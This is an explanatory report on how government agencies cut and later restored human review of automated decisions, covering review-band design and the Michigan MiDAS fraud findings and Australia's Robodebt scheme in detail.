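# Reversals in which organizations widened human review after automated decision failures

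## Which cases a person sees, and how to tell whether a change has lasted

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make or recommend decisions about people, such as whether to pay a benefit, approve a loan, demand a repayment or reject a job applicant. Some apply fixed rules, and others calculate a score from past cases. Organizations usually leave some cases to a human reviewer, but that share tends to shrink over time. Sometimes the reduced review causes harm, such as bills for debts people do not owe or public money paid to ineligible applicants, and the organization then returns some of the work to human reviewers.

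A change of that last kind is a reversal. The organization sends more cases to a person, or gives reviewers more time, information or power, because harm followed an earlier cut in human review. The main episodes come from Michigan's unemployment fraud system, the Australian welfare debt scheme Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, US pandemic loans and Australian aged care. It is hard to establish whether such reversals last once attention moves on, because an organization can cut human review without changing its rules.

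### How a case reaches a person

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes a common design with two cut-offs. For example, a benefit system might score each application by the estimated probability that the applicant is eligible. The system refuses applications below the lower cut-off, pays those at or above the upper one, and refers the rest, known as the review band, to a person. With cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.9, it would refuse an application that scores 0.1, pay one that scores 0.95, and refer one that scores 0.6.

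Banks have long worked this way. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US bank supervisor's examiner manual with text dating from March 2007, describes "cut-off bands" of scores within which a loan applicant gets additional judgmental review. It also describes a band for banks that use two scores, where an applicant who passes one and fails the other falls into a grey area.

Where the cut-offs go depends partly on how many cases the reviewers can take. Muric and Minton look for the pair of cut-offs that gives the most correct decisions while keeping the number of cases between them within that limit. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the system would otherwise choose the likelier answer, its chance of error on a case with score p is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Reviewing a case at 0.5 therefore removes half an expected error, and reviewing one at 0.95 removes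 a twentieth. When reviewers can take only a few cases, they prevent the most errors by taking those nearest 0.5, and each further batch of reviews prevents fewer errors than the one before. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves the same diminishing return for cases ranked by the expected saving from review.

Both results depend on accurate scores. If the system gives an ineligible applicant a score of 0.97, no reviewer sees the case. Muric and Minton also assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes, but reviewers at every agency make some.

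Systems that run on fixed rules may have no score. Their review band is the cases the procedure sends to an officer, such as every case in which two databases disagree about a person's income.

### Four ways the band narrows

Narrowing human review means sending fewer cases to a person, or giving that person less time, information or power. Widening is the opposite. The simplest way to narrow review is to move a cut-off, which may stop several thousand cases a month from reaching a person. The FDIC describes adjusting the cut-off score as one of the most common, and often the easiest, responses when a scoring model's performance declines.

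An organization can also drop a check altogether, as Australia's government did in 2016 when it removed manual checks on welfare debts under Robodebt. Batch approval, which US officials used for some pandemic loans, is nearly the same because one action approves many applications with little or no review of each.

A reduction in review time per case is harder to see from outside. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this for people who check drafts while other work waits. If a draft has probability π of containing an error, r minutes of review cut that probability to π × e^(−κr), where κ measures how fast review finds mistakes. Each minute of review also causes a loss θ by delaying the rest of the queue, and an error that escapes causes a loss K. A draft is therefore worth reviewing only if π exceeds θ/(κK). When the queue grows, θ rises, so more drafts get no review and the others get less. A backlog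 can therefore narrow review without anyone deciding to narrow it.

Information also matters, because a reviewer who sees only a score has little basis for questioning it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator on automated decision-making, lists what makes human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should consider the data and factors behind the decision, understand the system's limits, and have the discretion and authority to alter the result.

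The fourth way to narrow review is to take away that authority, called the override, which lets a reviewer replace the system's result with a different one. The FDIC gives reasonable grounds for caution with overrides, but not for abolishing them. It warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off score and undermines the bank's measurement of its own model, and it says in its manual that well-designed models are usually more reliable than subjective judgment. This reasoning depends on the bank regularly comparing its model with actual outcomes.

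Any of these changes can end in nominal review, where a person officially reviews decisions but cannot or does not change the results. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a manager whose recruitment software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated decisions.

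### A worked example

In an invented example, an agency decides 100,000 cases a month and sends 20,000 of them to reviewers. The tool is wrong in 2,000 of the reviewed cases and in 800 of the other 80,000. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see, or 1,400, and miss 600. Including the 800 errors in cases nobody reviewed, 1,400 errors remain undetected.

The agency then cuts the band to the 5,000 most doubtful cases, which contain 800 of the 2,000 errors. Reviewers now catch 560 errors, and 2,240 remain. At half an hour a case, the cut saves 7,500 hours a month but leaves 840 more errors uncorrected.

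A manager could defend narrowing the review band on the grounds that reviewers had been spending about nine hours for each error they caught in the 15,000 cases that leave it, compared with about four and a half hours in the 5,000 that stay. Whether nine hours is too much depends on how much an error harms the person or the public, which the staffing budget will not show.

The same agency could narrow human review in other ways, such as halving the time per case. The table estimates the effect with the formula from *Queue & AI*, under which a catch rate of 70% at thirty minutes per case falls to about 45% at fifteen.

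| What the agency does | Cases a person sees | Reviewer hours | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full band | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,400 |
| Moves the cut-offs | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,240 |
| Halves the time per case | 20,000 | 5,000 | about 1,900 |
| Drops the check | 0 | 0 | 2,800 |
| Removes the override | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2,800 |

Without the override, the agency pays for 10,000 hours of review and makes the same errors it would have made with no reviewers. A monthly count of reviewed cases would not change.

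The 70% catch rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in US food benefits, first assumes that human checks succeed half the time, then tries 80% and 90%. In the invented agency, the cut to 5,000 cases adds 600 errors if reviewers catch half of what they see, and 1,080 if they catch 90%. Narrowing review therefore appears to add the fewest errors where review is already poor. An agency that overloads its reviewers before measuring their performance may correctly conclude that they add very little, and cut review further. The example also leaves out correct results that reviewers wrongly change, which would weaken the case for a wide band.

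The 7,500 hours appear in the next month's accounts. The 840 errors take longer to surface. In lending, the delay is built into the method, because FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. If the invented agency also needed two years to notice its errors, it would by then have made 20,160 more. Some errors never surface. According to the FDIC's manual, banks have to infer how refused applicants would have behaved, because lending to them to find out would cost too much.

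### Accusing the innocent and paying the ineligible

The example counts all errors equally, although their effects differ. A wrongful accusation penalizes someone who did nothing wrong, for instance by demanding that they repay a benefit they were entitled to, while a wrongful approval pays or accepts someone who was not eligible.

To prevent a wrongful accusation, a person has to look at the case before the notice goes out. After that, the accused must find old payslips, lodge an appeal and perhaps manage on less money while it runs, and even a successful appeal only repairs harm that a review would have prevented. Under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement counts only if it comes before the organization applies the decision, while somebody can still change it. To prevent a wrongful approval, the check has to come before payment. This delays the applicant, which in an emergency is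 a serious harm to people who qualify, but after payment the agency has to chase money that may already be gone.

People have reason to complain about a false debt notice but not about money they receive by mistake, so complaints data will reveal false accusations far better than mistaken approvals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, recommends in *Automated Decision Making* (2025) that agencies monitor this data. Lenders have the reverse problem, because they eventually see which approved borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

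The costs of the two errors also differ, which affects where the cut-offs should be. Under the rule in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, a case should go to a reviewer when the chance of error times the cost of that error exceeds the cost of review, assuming the reviewer is always right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a review costs $20, a wrongful accusation does $2,000 of harm and a wrongful approval does $200. A person should then review every accusation with more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but only those approvals with more than a 10% chance, so the two need different cut-offs. An agency can therefore widen review of one without the other, and an agency that has just lost money to fraud has little reason to start with accusations.

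### Four tests of a reversal

An announcement that people will check decisions again is easy to document, but finding out what happened afterwards takes more work and requires answering four questions.

The text of a rule is weak evidence that the review is still in place years later in the same programme. Cut-off scores become less predictive as the economy and the population change, as the FDIC points out, so an unchanged cut-off may send quite a different share of cases to people after five years. The number of cases that reach a person each month is better evidence, where an agency publishes it. Some programmes close after a scandal, so it isn't possible to test whether the review would have lasted.

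A rule requiring human review can also stay in place while the review itself gets worse, so the second test is whether practice matches the rule. Organizations' own accounts are not much help in judging this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organizations that had adopted AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. But when the ICO looked at recruitment, most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, while the evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make decisions without human involvement. The Ombudsman warns of similar gaps between how a system is designed and how staff use it.

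*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes better measures. Operators would report the share of cases under review, the time each takes, how often reviewers correct something, how many known machine errors they let through, and how many correct results they make wrong. The number of errors let through is probably the most informative, because a low correction rate may mean either that reviewers have given up or that the tool is good, and only a sample of cases with known errors can show which.

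The third test is whether staff numbers keep up with the cases. At 150 working hours a month each, the invented agency needed about 67 reviewers for its full band and 17 for the narrow one, so widening the band again means finding and training 50 people. If its caseload then grows by 30% and its staff does not, time per case falls from 30 minutes to 23. Weak reviewers make the shortage worse. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when businesses can rely on AI agents, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. Under the document-recognition proposal, a system does not qualify to decide alone if no cut-off meets both the accuracy target and the limit on reviewers' time. An agency short of staff will be tempted instead to move the cut-offs until its existing reviewers can handle the cases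 in the band.

The final test is whether the lesson reached new programmes, because an agency may repair the system that failed and build the next one without the same protection. Written guidance is poor evidence that the protection carried over. A cross-agency working group published the first edition of the Ombudsman's guide in February 2007, nine years before Robodebt dropped its manual checks. The 2025 edition says that decisions that severely affect people need more scrutiny and an advance plan for correcting errors, but its checklist is still not mandatory.

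Regulators elsewhere have also been writing guidance. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) went out for consultation in March 2025, and the Dutch government announced the resulting guidelines in July, in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). In Britain, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The fourth test depends on whether a programme that started after the failure gives a person the time and power to change its results.

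## Michigan's automated fraud findings and the return of human decisions in 2015

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs and reclaims money it should not have paid. On October 1, 2013, it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could issue a finding of fraud, set the penalty and start collecting it before any employee had looked at the case. The trade magazine Government Technology reports that this continued until August 7, 2015, and that the agency also ran claims dating back to 2007 through the system.

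### A tender for decisions without staff

The agency's previous software had left room for human discretion. When the agency sought bids for a replacement, it required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and decide cases using existing information when someone had not answered a questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts this in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a suit five claimants brought against the agency's contractors and several of its officials.

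The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, helped write the tender, but in a separate report it recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so overriding a proposal would still have been slower than accepting it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which employees hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, although that hesitation had been something of a safeguard.

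Michigan law already required the agency to designate representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. The court thought MiDAS was clearly not one of these representatives. The agency had therefore dropped human review even though a statute required it, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the later statute.

### From a wage mismatch to a seized tax refund

According to the District Court's December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS sent a claimant a questionnaire when it detected a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits the claimant had drawn. Claimants had ten days to answer if they had chosen electronic notices and fourteen if they used paper. The form did not include any facts about the suspected fraud or state that failing to answer would lead to a finding of fraud.

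Anyone who missed the deadline to answer received a default finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that the false information was not deliberate. MiDAS was not programmed to judge intent, even though intent separates fraud from a mistake.

In the notices, the agency demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount, and gave claimants 30 days to appeal. It then intercepted their state and federal tax refunds and, if these did not cover the debt, took money from their wages.

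Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five claimants, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an agency employee opened a fraud case after her former employer disputed her claim, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer it, and she later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails. In May 2015 the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

The agency created many of the mismatches itself by spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. It did this because it often had only quarterly wage reports from employers, while claimants drew benefits by the week. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the thirteen weeks, including the eight on benefits. Khadija Cole, another claimant, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in every week from April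 5 to June 28, 2014. MiDAS charged her $362 for each of those thirteen weeks, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that total.

Appealing on time did not necessarily stop collection. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described the case of Grant Bauserman, who was told in December 2014 that he owed $19,910 and protested on time. The agency took his tax refund the following June. It did not review the information he had sent until September 2015, when it concluded that he had been eligible all along and cancelled the debt. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit reported by FOX 17 (2016), a Michigan television station.

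### Error rates with and without a person

The agency later re-examined its findings and counted those the computer had made alone separately from those in which an employee had taken part. The two groups can therefore be compared, which is not possible in most such cases.

The most widely quoted error rate, 93%, comes from a first review in 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 fraud cases, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of them. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), a construction union body, 20,965 of the reviewed cases, or 93%, turned out not to be fraud. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School STPP (2024) presents 93% as the error rate for the whole period, but the figure covers only this first batch.

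*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the full results of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's review of 62,784 cases in which it had penalized someone who did not appeal. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The computer had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The agency's earlier *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave a slightly higher interim reversal rate for cases with some staff involvement.

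| Findings re-examined | Cases | Reversed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first batch, 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, interim count, May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final count, August 2017 | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count, August 2017 | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

If the 40,195 include the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest, which would explain the drop from 93% to 85%.

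The error rate was roughly half as high when a person took part. If the computer-only findings had been wrong 44% of the time, the agency would have made about 16,500 fewer false findings. That figure may overstate the investigators' contribution, since they may have received the cases with better evidence. It may also understate their contribution, because the review covered only people the agency had penalized and so left out every case that an investigator looked at and dropped.

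A 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud, and the interim report explains much of it. In 72% of the reversals among cases with staff involvement, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. An employee who averages wages this way will get the same wrong answer as the computer, however careful they are. In another 15%, the agency later contacted the claimant and learned something new, which an investigator with enough time might have done at the start.

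The court's description of individual files suggests that some of this human involvement was nominal. Employees applied the same decision rules as MiDAS, which required a finding of fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but her file shows that the automatic process moved her cases from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. In Michelle Davison's file, employees' names appear beside almost every step. But after a letter to her came back undelivered and she telephoned with a new address, nobody sent the questionnaire again. Davison won her appeal in 2017.

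These reversal rates measure errors about fraud, not overpayment. According to the agency's final report, most of the reversals involved claimants who were not entitled to the benefits but had not intended to deceive anyone. The agency was judging its own work. Appeals provide an outside check, and Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit in which only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed.

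### The order of August 2015 and the law that followed

Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director, stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 after employees warned that the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor, which was then reviewing the agency, wrote to her in September that fraud findings required a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations, and that an automated system could not make such findings. Moffet-Massey replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found no such limit. The department formally ruled against the agency in November.

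So the agency had widened human review while insisting it did not have to, and a later director could have switched the feature back on. The agency was also vague at first about what employees would do. FOX 17 (2016) reported in April that it had promised to have employees double-check MiDAS's findings, which is less than having them make the findings. By May 2017, the agency said that only trained staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud.

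The order also did not immediately help people whom MiDAS had already accused. Hyon Pak, another of the five claimants, lost a federal tax refund in 2016 over findings from December 2014 that the agency eventually reversed. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency announced a settlement in the federal suit *Zynda v. Arwood* that made the new practices binding. The state also agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and to review the old findings. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

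The legislature later prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. On its face, this goes further than requiring human review, because an employee who approved a finding with no evidence beyond the discrepancy would also violate the law.

Compensation took much longer. Bauserman and others sued the agency for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. In 2017 an appeals court held that they had sued too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court revived the claims of Bauserman and one other plaintiff. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people can seek damages from the state for such violations unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. The dissenters mainly argued that only the legislature can create such a claim. The state then settled for $20 million, nearly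 nine years after the first automatic findings.

In the federal case against individual officials, by contrast, the appeals court ruled for the two remaining supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

Michigan does well on the first of the four tests, which is whether the restored review is still in place years later. The state appears not to have resumed automatic fraud findings, even after a change of governor, the pandemic and the end of MiDAS.

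### The pandemic surge

The agency kept MiDAS for its other work. Steve Gray, who became director in June 2019, had helped expose the false findings as an advocate for claimants. Bridge Michigan reported that the system had few if any defenders in the new administration, but MiDAS was still running when claims surged during the pandemic in 2020.

This time the costly error was wrongly approving claims. The agency pointed out in its *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that lawmakers of both parties had pressed it to get money out quickly. The Detroit Free Press reported that the agency had paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims. The 2015 reversal covered accusations, not payments, so these losses do not show that it had faded. They show that a safeguard against wrongful accusations does little to prevent wrongful approvals.

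They also strained the agency's staffing. It took on thousands of people, and WKAR's *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022) reports that it failed to do proper background checks on more than 5,500 new employees.

Another audit, in December 2023, examined how the agency handled suspected fraud between January 2020 and December 8, 2022. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by the Mackinac Center, the agency received 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after a manual review. It also opened 2.1 million fraud investigations, about 60,000 a month, and closed 72.7% of them, partly because of rules built into MiDAS. That would leave about 570,000 open, but the article reports about 800,000, so the two counts probably use different definitions. The agency had paid nothing in nearly 80% of the open cases, which kept money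 from impostors but also left genuine claimants without benefits.

By these figures, Michigan fails the staffing test, because the agency hired on a large scale and still could not keep up with the cases. It is harder to say whether practice matched the rule. Employees closed 99.9% of referrals, but that rate does not show how long they spent on each or how often they were right. Finding out would require a re-examination like the one in 2017, this time of findings made by employees. In its response to the audit, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023), the agency said it had resolved the problems or addressed them in its reforms, and it pointed to 162 people charged with fraud.

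Demands for repayment have also continued. Bridge Michigan reported in July 2021 that 648,000 people might have to pay back benefits because of a change in the rules. In *Unemployment agency balances legal duty with support for claimants*, Palmer (2025), the agency's current director, explained why it had again asked some claimants for money. The agency can demand repayment without alleging fraud, and the ban on computer-only findings does not cover those demands. Claimants can instead appeal or ask for relief from repayment. Michigan changed the rules for both in July 2026, according to The Alpena News' *What you need to know about changes to unemployment law* (2026).

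### The replacement for MiDAS

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a successor in November 2022, under a $78 million contract. Its director told Bridge Michigan that the work would take two years, but it took about four. According to the agency, the employer part of the new system, called MiUI, opened on February 23, 2026, and the claimant part on November 9. Funding for such work has become less certain. Hedin (2026), in *Michigan, 13 other states suing Trump administration over termination of unemployment funding*, reported in October that the states wanted back several million dollars that the US Department of Labor had withdrawn from improvements to their unemployment systems.

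The fourth test is whether the lesson carried over, and it applies to MiUI because that is the closest thing Michigan has to a new programme. The stated aim is encouraging. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) describes a plan to automate routine work so that employees can give complex claims more individual attention. The agency also says that MiUI will identify fraudulent claims through links to other databases and provide "streamlined manual processes", which could mean better tools for employees or fewer steps that involve them.

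Claimants now have to confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks, and the agency has warned that some will receive notices saying they were late because of the change. They may also receive a fact-finding questionnaire, which the agency urges them to answer promptly. MiDAS cases went through a similar stage, but Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026) reports that this time the agency has promised to review each situation individually and expects to excuse most of the delays. As of early December 2026, the claimants' side of MiUI is less than a month old, so it is too soon to judge the system. The number of people who lose benefits because they did not answer will be an early indication of how well it works.

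## Robodebt: manual checks removed in 2016 and restored by 2020

Under the scheme commonly known as Robodebt, the Australian government told current and former welfare recipients to repay benefits based on estimates of their earnings. The Department of Human Services, renamed Services Australia in 2019, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019 through Centrelink, its welfare payments programme. As in Michigan, the estimates often came from spreading wages evenly over time, a method known as income averaging. The department gave its staff a larger role more than once during those years, but it kept averaging incomes until the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful.

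### Twenty thousand investigations a year

Since 2004 the department had compared the earnings people reported to Centrelink with the earnings their employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports that the comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year and that officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk of overpayment. The department did not investigate the rest because doing so by hand cost too much.

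An officer first asked the recipient for payslips. If these did not arrive or were inconclusive, the officer used legal powers to obtain payroll records from the employer, which showed the person's earnings for each fortnight. Officers needed fortnightly figures because Australian law sets benefits by the fortnight, while the tax office assesses income by the year. Under the department's guidelines, officers could average the annual figure only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual fortnightly earnings.

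Officers used averaging, their last resort, fairly often. Services Australia later examined a small sample of its old cases and found that 17% of those from 2009 and 24% of those from 2011 had led to debts based at least partly on averaging, according to the Ombudsman's report *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021). The agency did not explain how it had drawn the sample. If the sample was typical, officers were averaging in roughly 3,000 to 5,000 cases a year, so the older practice probably produced some false debts too.

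### Officers lose the employers' records

The department made its most damaging change, averaging the tax office's figures, while staff still handled every case. In a 2015 test on 2,600 recipients, staff used these averages to work out debts before or during a phone call. About 70% of the cases ended in a debt, and the average debt was 2,546 Australian dollars. The appeal rate was 2%, below the usual rate.

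Only 40% of recipients in the pilot got in touch after the first letter, so the department would have to decide most cases without hearing from the person concerned. Few people appealed, but officials had changed the debt in seven of the eight appeals they had decided by the time of the pilot report, mostly to correct slight miscalculations.

From July 2015, officers worked through another 100,000 discrepancies in what the department called an interim process. They no longer asked employers for records when calculating a debt. If a recipient did not call within 21 days, or gave incomplete answers, the officer averaged the recipient's annual income. This already narrowed human review, because officers no longer had the information they needed to notice a false debt.

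The automated system, called the Online Compliance Intervention, started in July 2016 with about 1,000 cases and went into full use that September. It sent letters, collected recipients' answers, calculated debts and issued demands. During the initial assessment, an officer saw a case only if the system could not accept the evidence a recipient had entered. Someone who did not reply, or who accepted the tax office's figures, could receive a debt notice without any officer looking at the case.

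The department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17, nearly forty times the old annual number. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017), a trade press article, cites a reported 20,000 debt collection notices a week, as many cases as officers had previously investigated in a year. Those notices were probably first letters about a discrepancy, not debts. *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019), an earlier report by the same Ombudsman, states that the department raised 139,613 debts in the ten months to April 2017.

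The department also gave the least human attention to the most doubtful cases, where review is most useful. Officers had always handled the strongest mismatches, and the interim process covered the next 100,000, which left the weakest for the computer. Glenn noted that these may have included more discrepancies that would turn out not to be debts.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights. They then lose the job, claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully report no income. Averaging spreads the $26,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so the person appears to have failed to report $13,000 earned while on benefits.

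The size of the debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as income rises. In a hypothetical case, a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. An income of $1,000 would cut it by $450, so over 13 fortnights the person would appear to owe $5,850, although the true debt is zero. The department could also charge a 10% recovery fee, bringing the total to $6,435.

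The result also depends on the employment dates the employer gave the tax office, because the system spread income over that period, which was not always the whole year. If the employer in the example had recorded that the job ended halfway through the year, the system would have assigned $2,000 to each working fortnight and nothing to the others, and no debt would have appeared. The false debt arises if the employer reports employment for the whole year. Glenn describes how this could happen to a student who works for two weeks in each holiday break, if the employer reports a single continuous job.

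Glenn describes a similar case, that of Ms H, who left a business in November 2010 and later claimed unemployment benefit. The tax data recorded her as working there for the whole financial year, and she received a debt notice for $5,874.53. The business had since changed hands several times, and she could not get payslips. She uploaded bank statements and her employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked there all year. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

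Glenn found that averaging sometimes favoured the recipient too. But the department had never modelled how many debts were too high or too low, or by how much, so it could not say how often the method harmed people.

### The recipient has to disprove the debt

Under the older practice, an officer normally had to find out what a person had earned before claiming a debt. Under the online system, the department started from the tax office's figures, and the recipient had to show that the average was wrong. The department gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. Until January 2017, its first letter did not include the compliance team's phone number.

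People could be given a false debt after confirming a correct income figure. Mr S, a casual security guard in Glenn's report, accepted the tax office's total for his annual income because it was right. He did not realise that the system would spread it over his whole period of employment, including fortnights when he had not worked. The department demanded $3,777.43 and later reduced the debt to zero.

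Recipients who understood the problem still needed evidence, sometimes from as far back as 2010, though the tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. Some former employers had closed, and others had archived their payroll files. The department could legally demand records from employers and banks, but recipients could not.

When people did not respond, the system usually also added the 10% recovery fee. About 71% of the debts from July 2016 to January 2017 included the fee.

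The most widely quoted error rate for this period is 20%, which Bushell-Embling also reported. Glenn rejected calling it an error rate. The figure was the share of people who explained the discrepancy after receiving a letter and turned out to owe nothing, and it had been about the same under the older practice. This doesn't show that the debts were equally accurate, because the figure couldn't include people who owed nothing but never replied. When people didn't reply, officers had previously contacted their employers, but the new system averaged their income instead.

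### More staff, same calculation

After public criticism, the department paused the system in January 2017 and introduced a revised version, Employment Income Confirmation, in February. This was the largest of the changes that partially widened human review. A compliance officer now took over if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had neither payslips nor bank statements, or might have had certain kinds of income, such as compensation payments. The department sent its first letters by registered post and gave recipients 28 days from delivery to respond.

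The department later added more safeguards. By the time of Manthorpe's 2019 report, it had to confirm that the person had received the letter, and an officer had to try to phone at least twice before raising a debt against someone who had not responded. The department took on 500 temporary staff in September 2017 and another 1,000 people in early 2018. In the second half of 2018, callers to the compliance line waited about 50 seconds.

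The department stopped sending new cases to the previous version in mid-September 2018 and opened the last version, Check and Update Past Income, in October. It added little staff involvement. Recipients without payslips saw an explanation of averaging, a warning that they might repay more than they needed to, and advice to phone if their hours or pay had varied.

Better automation may have protected more people at this stage than extra staff did. In July 2018 the department introduced a tool that predicted which discrepancies would lead to no debt or one too small to pursue. By December it had closed about 67,000 cases without contacting the recipients.

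Services Australia's staff guide, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, lists the scheme's successive names. The table compares the versions with the older practice.

| Version | Start | What staff did | When actual earnings were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older practice | 2004 | Investigated about 20,000 cases a year and asked employers for records | Officer averaged as a last resort |
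| Manual pilot | Early 2015 | Calculated debts before or during a call | Officer averaged |
| Interim process | July 2015 | Handled 100,000 cases without asking employers | Officer averaged |
| Online Compliance Intervention | July 2016 | Dealt with evidence the system could not accept | System averaged |
| Employment Income Confirmation | February 2017 | Took over disputed and complex cases, and later phoned people before raising a debt | Department averaged |
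| Check and Update Past Income | October 2018 | Much the same | Department averaged |

None of these versions brought back the routine request to employers. In May 2017 the department told staff to use its legal powers to obtain records for people who could not reasonably get them themselves, but staff used those powers only about 570 times between April 2017 and December 2018. The department opened more than 673,000 cases in sixteen months of that period, so staff used the powers in fewer than one case in a thousand.

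### Why averaging survived

Dropping the requests to employers was one of the scheme's main savings. Restoring them for everyone who did not reply would have brought back the work that had limited the department to 20,000 investigations a year. Phone calls cost much less, but an officer who called twice and got no answer gained no information about the person's earnings beyond what was already in the computer system.

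In 2018 the department began working through the cases of people who had received a letter but had not replied or finished the process. From May it handled about 8,000 of them a week. If staff could not reach someone, the department could raise the debt using tax office data. The restored review was close to nominal for the people staff could not reach, because an officer took part but had no new evidence that could change the result.

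The Ombudsman's office treated averaging mainly as a communication problem. Glenn recommended that the department explain the method more clearly and consider how to reduce the risk of recovering too much, but did not recommend that it stop averaging. Two years later Manthorpe was still asking for clearer letters, and approved the text of a flyer with an example in which a recipient called Susan owes $1,015 if the department averages her income and $995 if she supplies the real amounts.

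The difference in Susan's example is only $20 because she is on benefits in all three fortnights, so averaging just moves her income between fortnights in which it already counts. Recipients such as Ms H received much larger false debts because averaging moved income they had earned while not claiming into their time on benefits.

The department had reduced or cancelled the equivalent of 16% of the debts it raised up to April 2017, but only 8% of those it raised from May 2017 to August 2018. Manthorpe cited the fall as evidence that the department's efforts were working. But the department normally reduced a debt only after someone came back with better information, so the figures left out people who paid without objecting and people who could not find their payslips. Services Australia later found that it had used averaging for about 70% of the debts it raised under the scheme.

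Some officials also misled the people responsible for checking the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, covers six people referred by the Royal Commission into the scheme. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at the department, intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers in 2015, during preparation of a cabinet committee submission on the proposal that became the scheme. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

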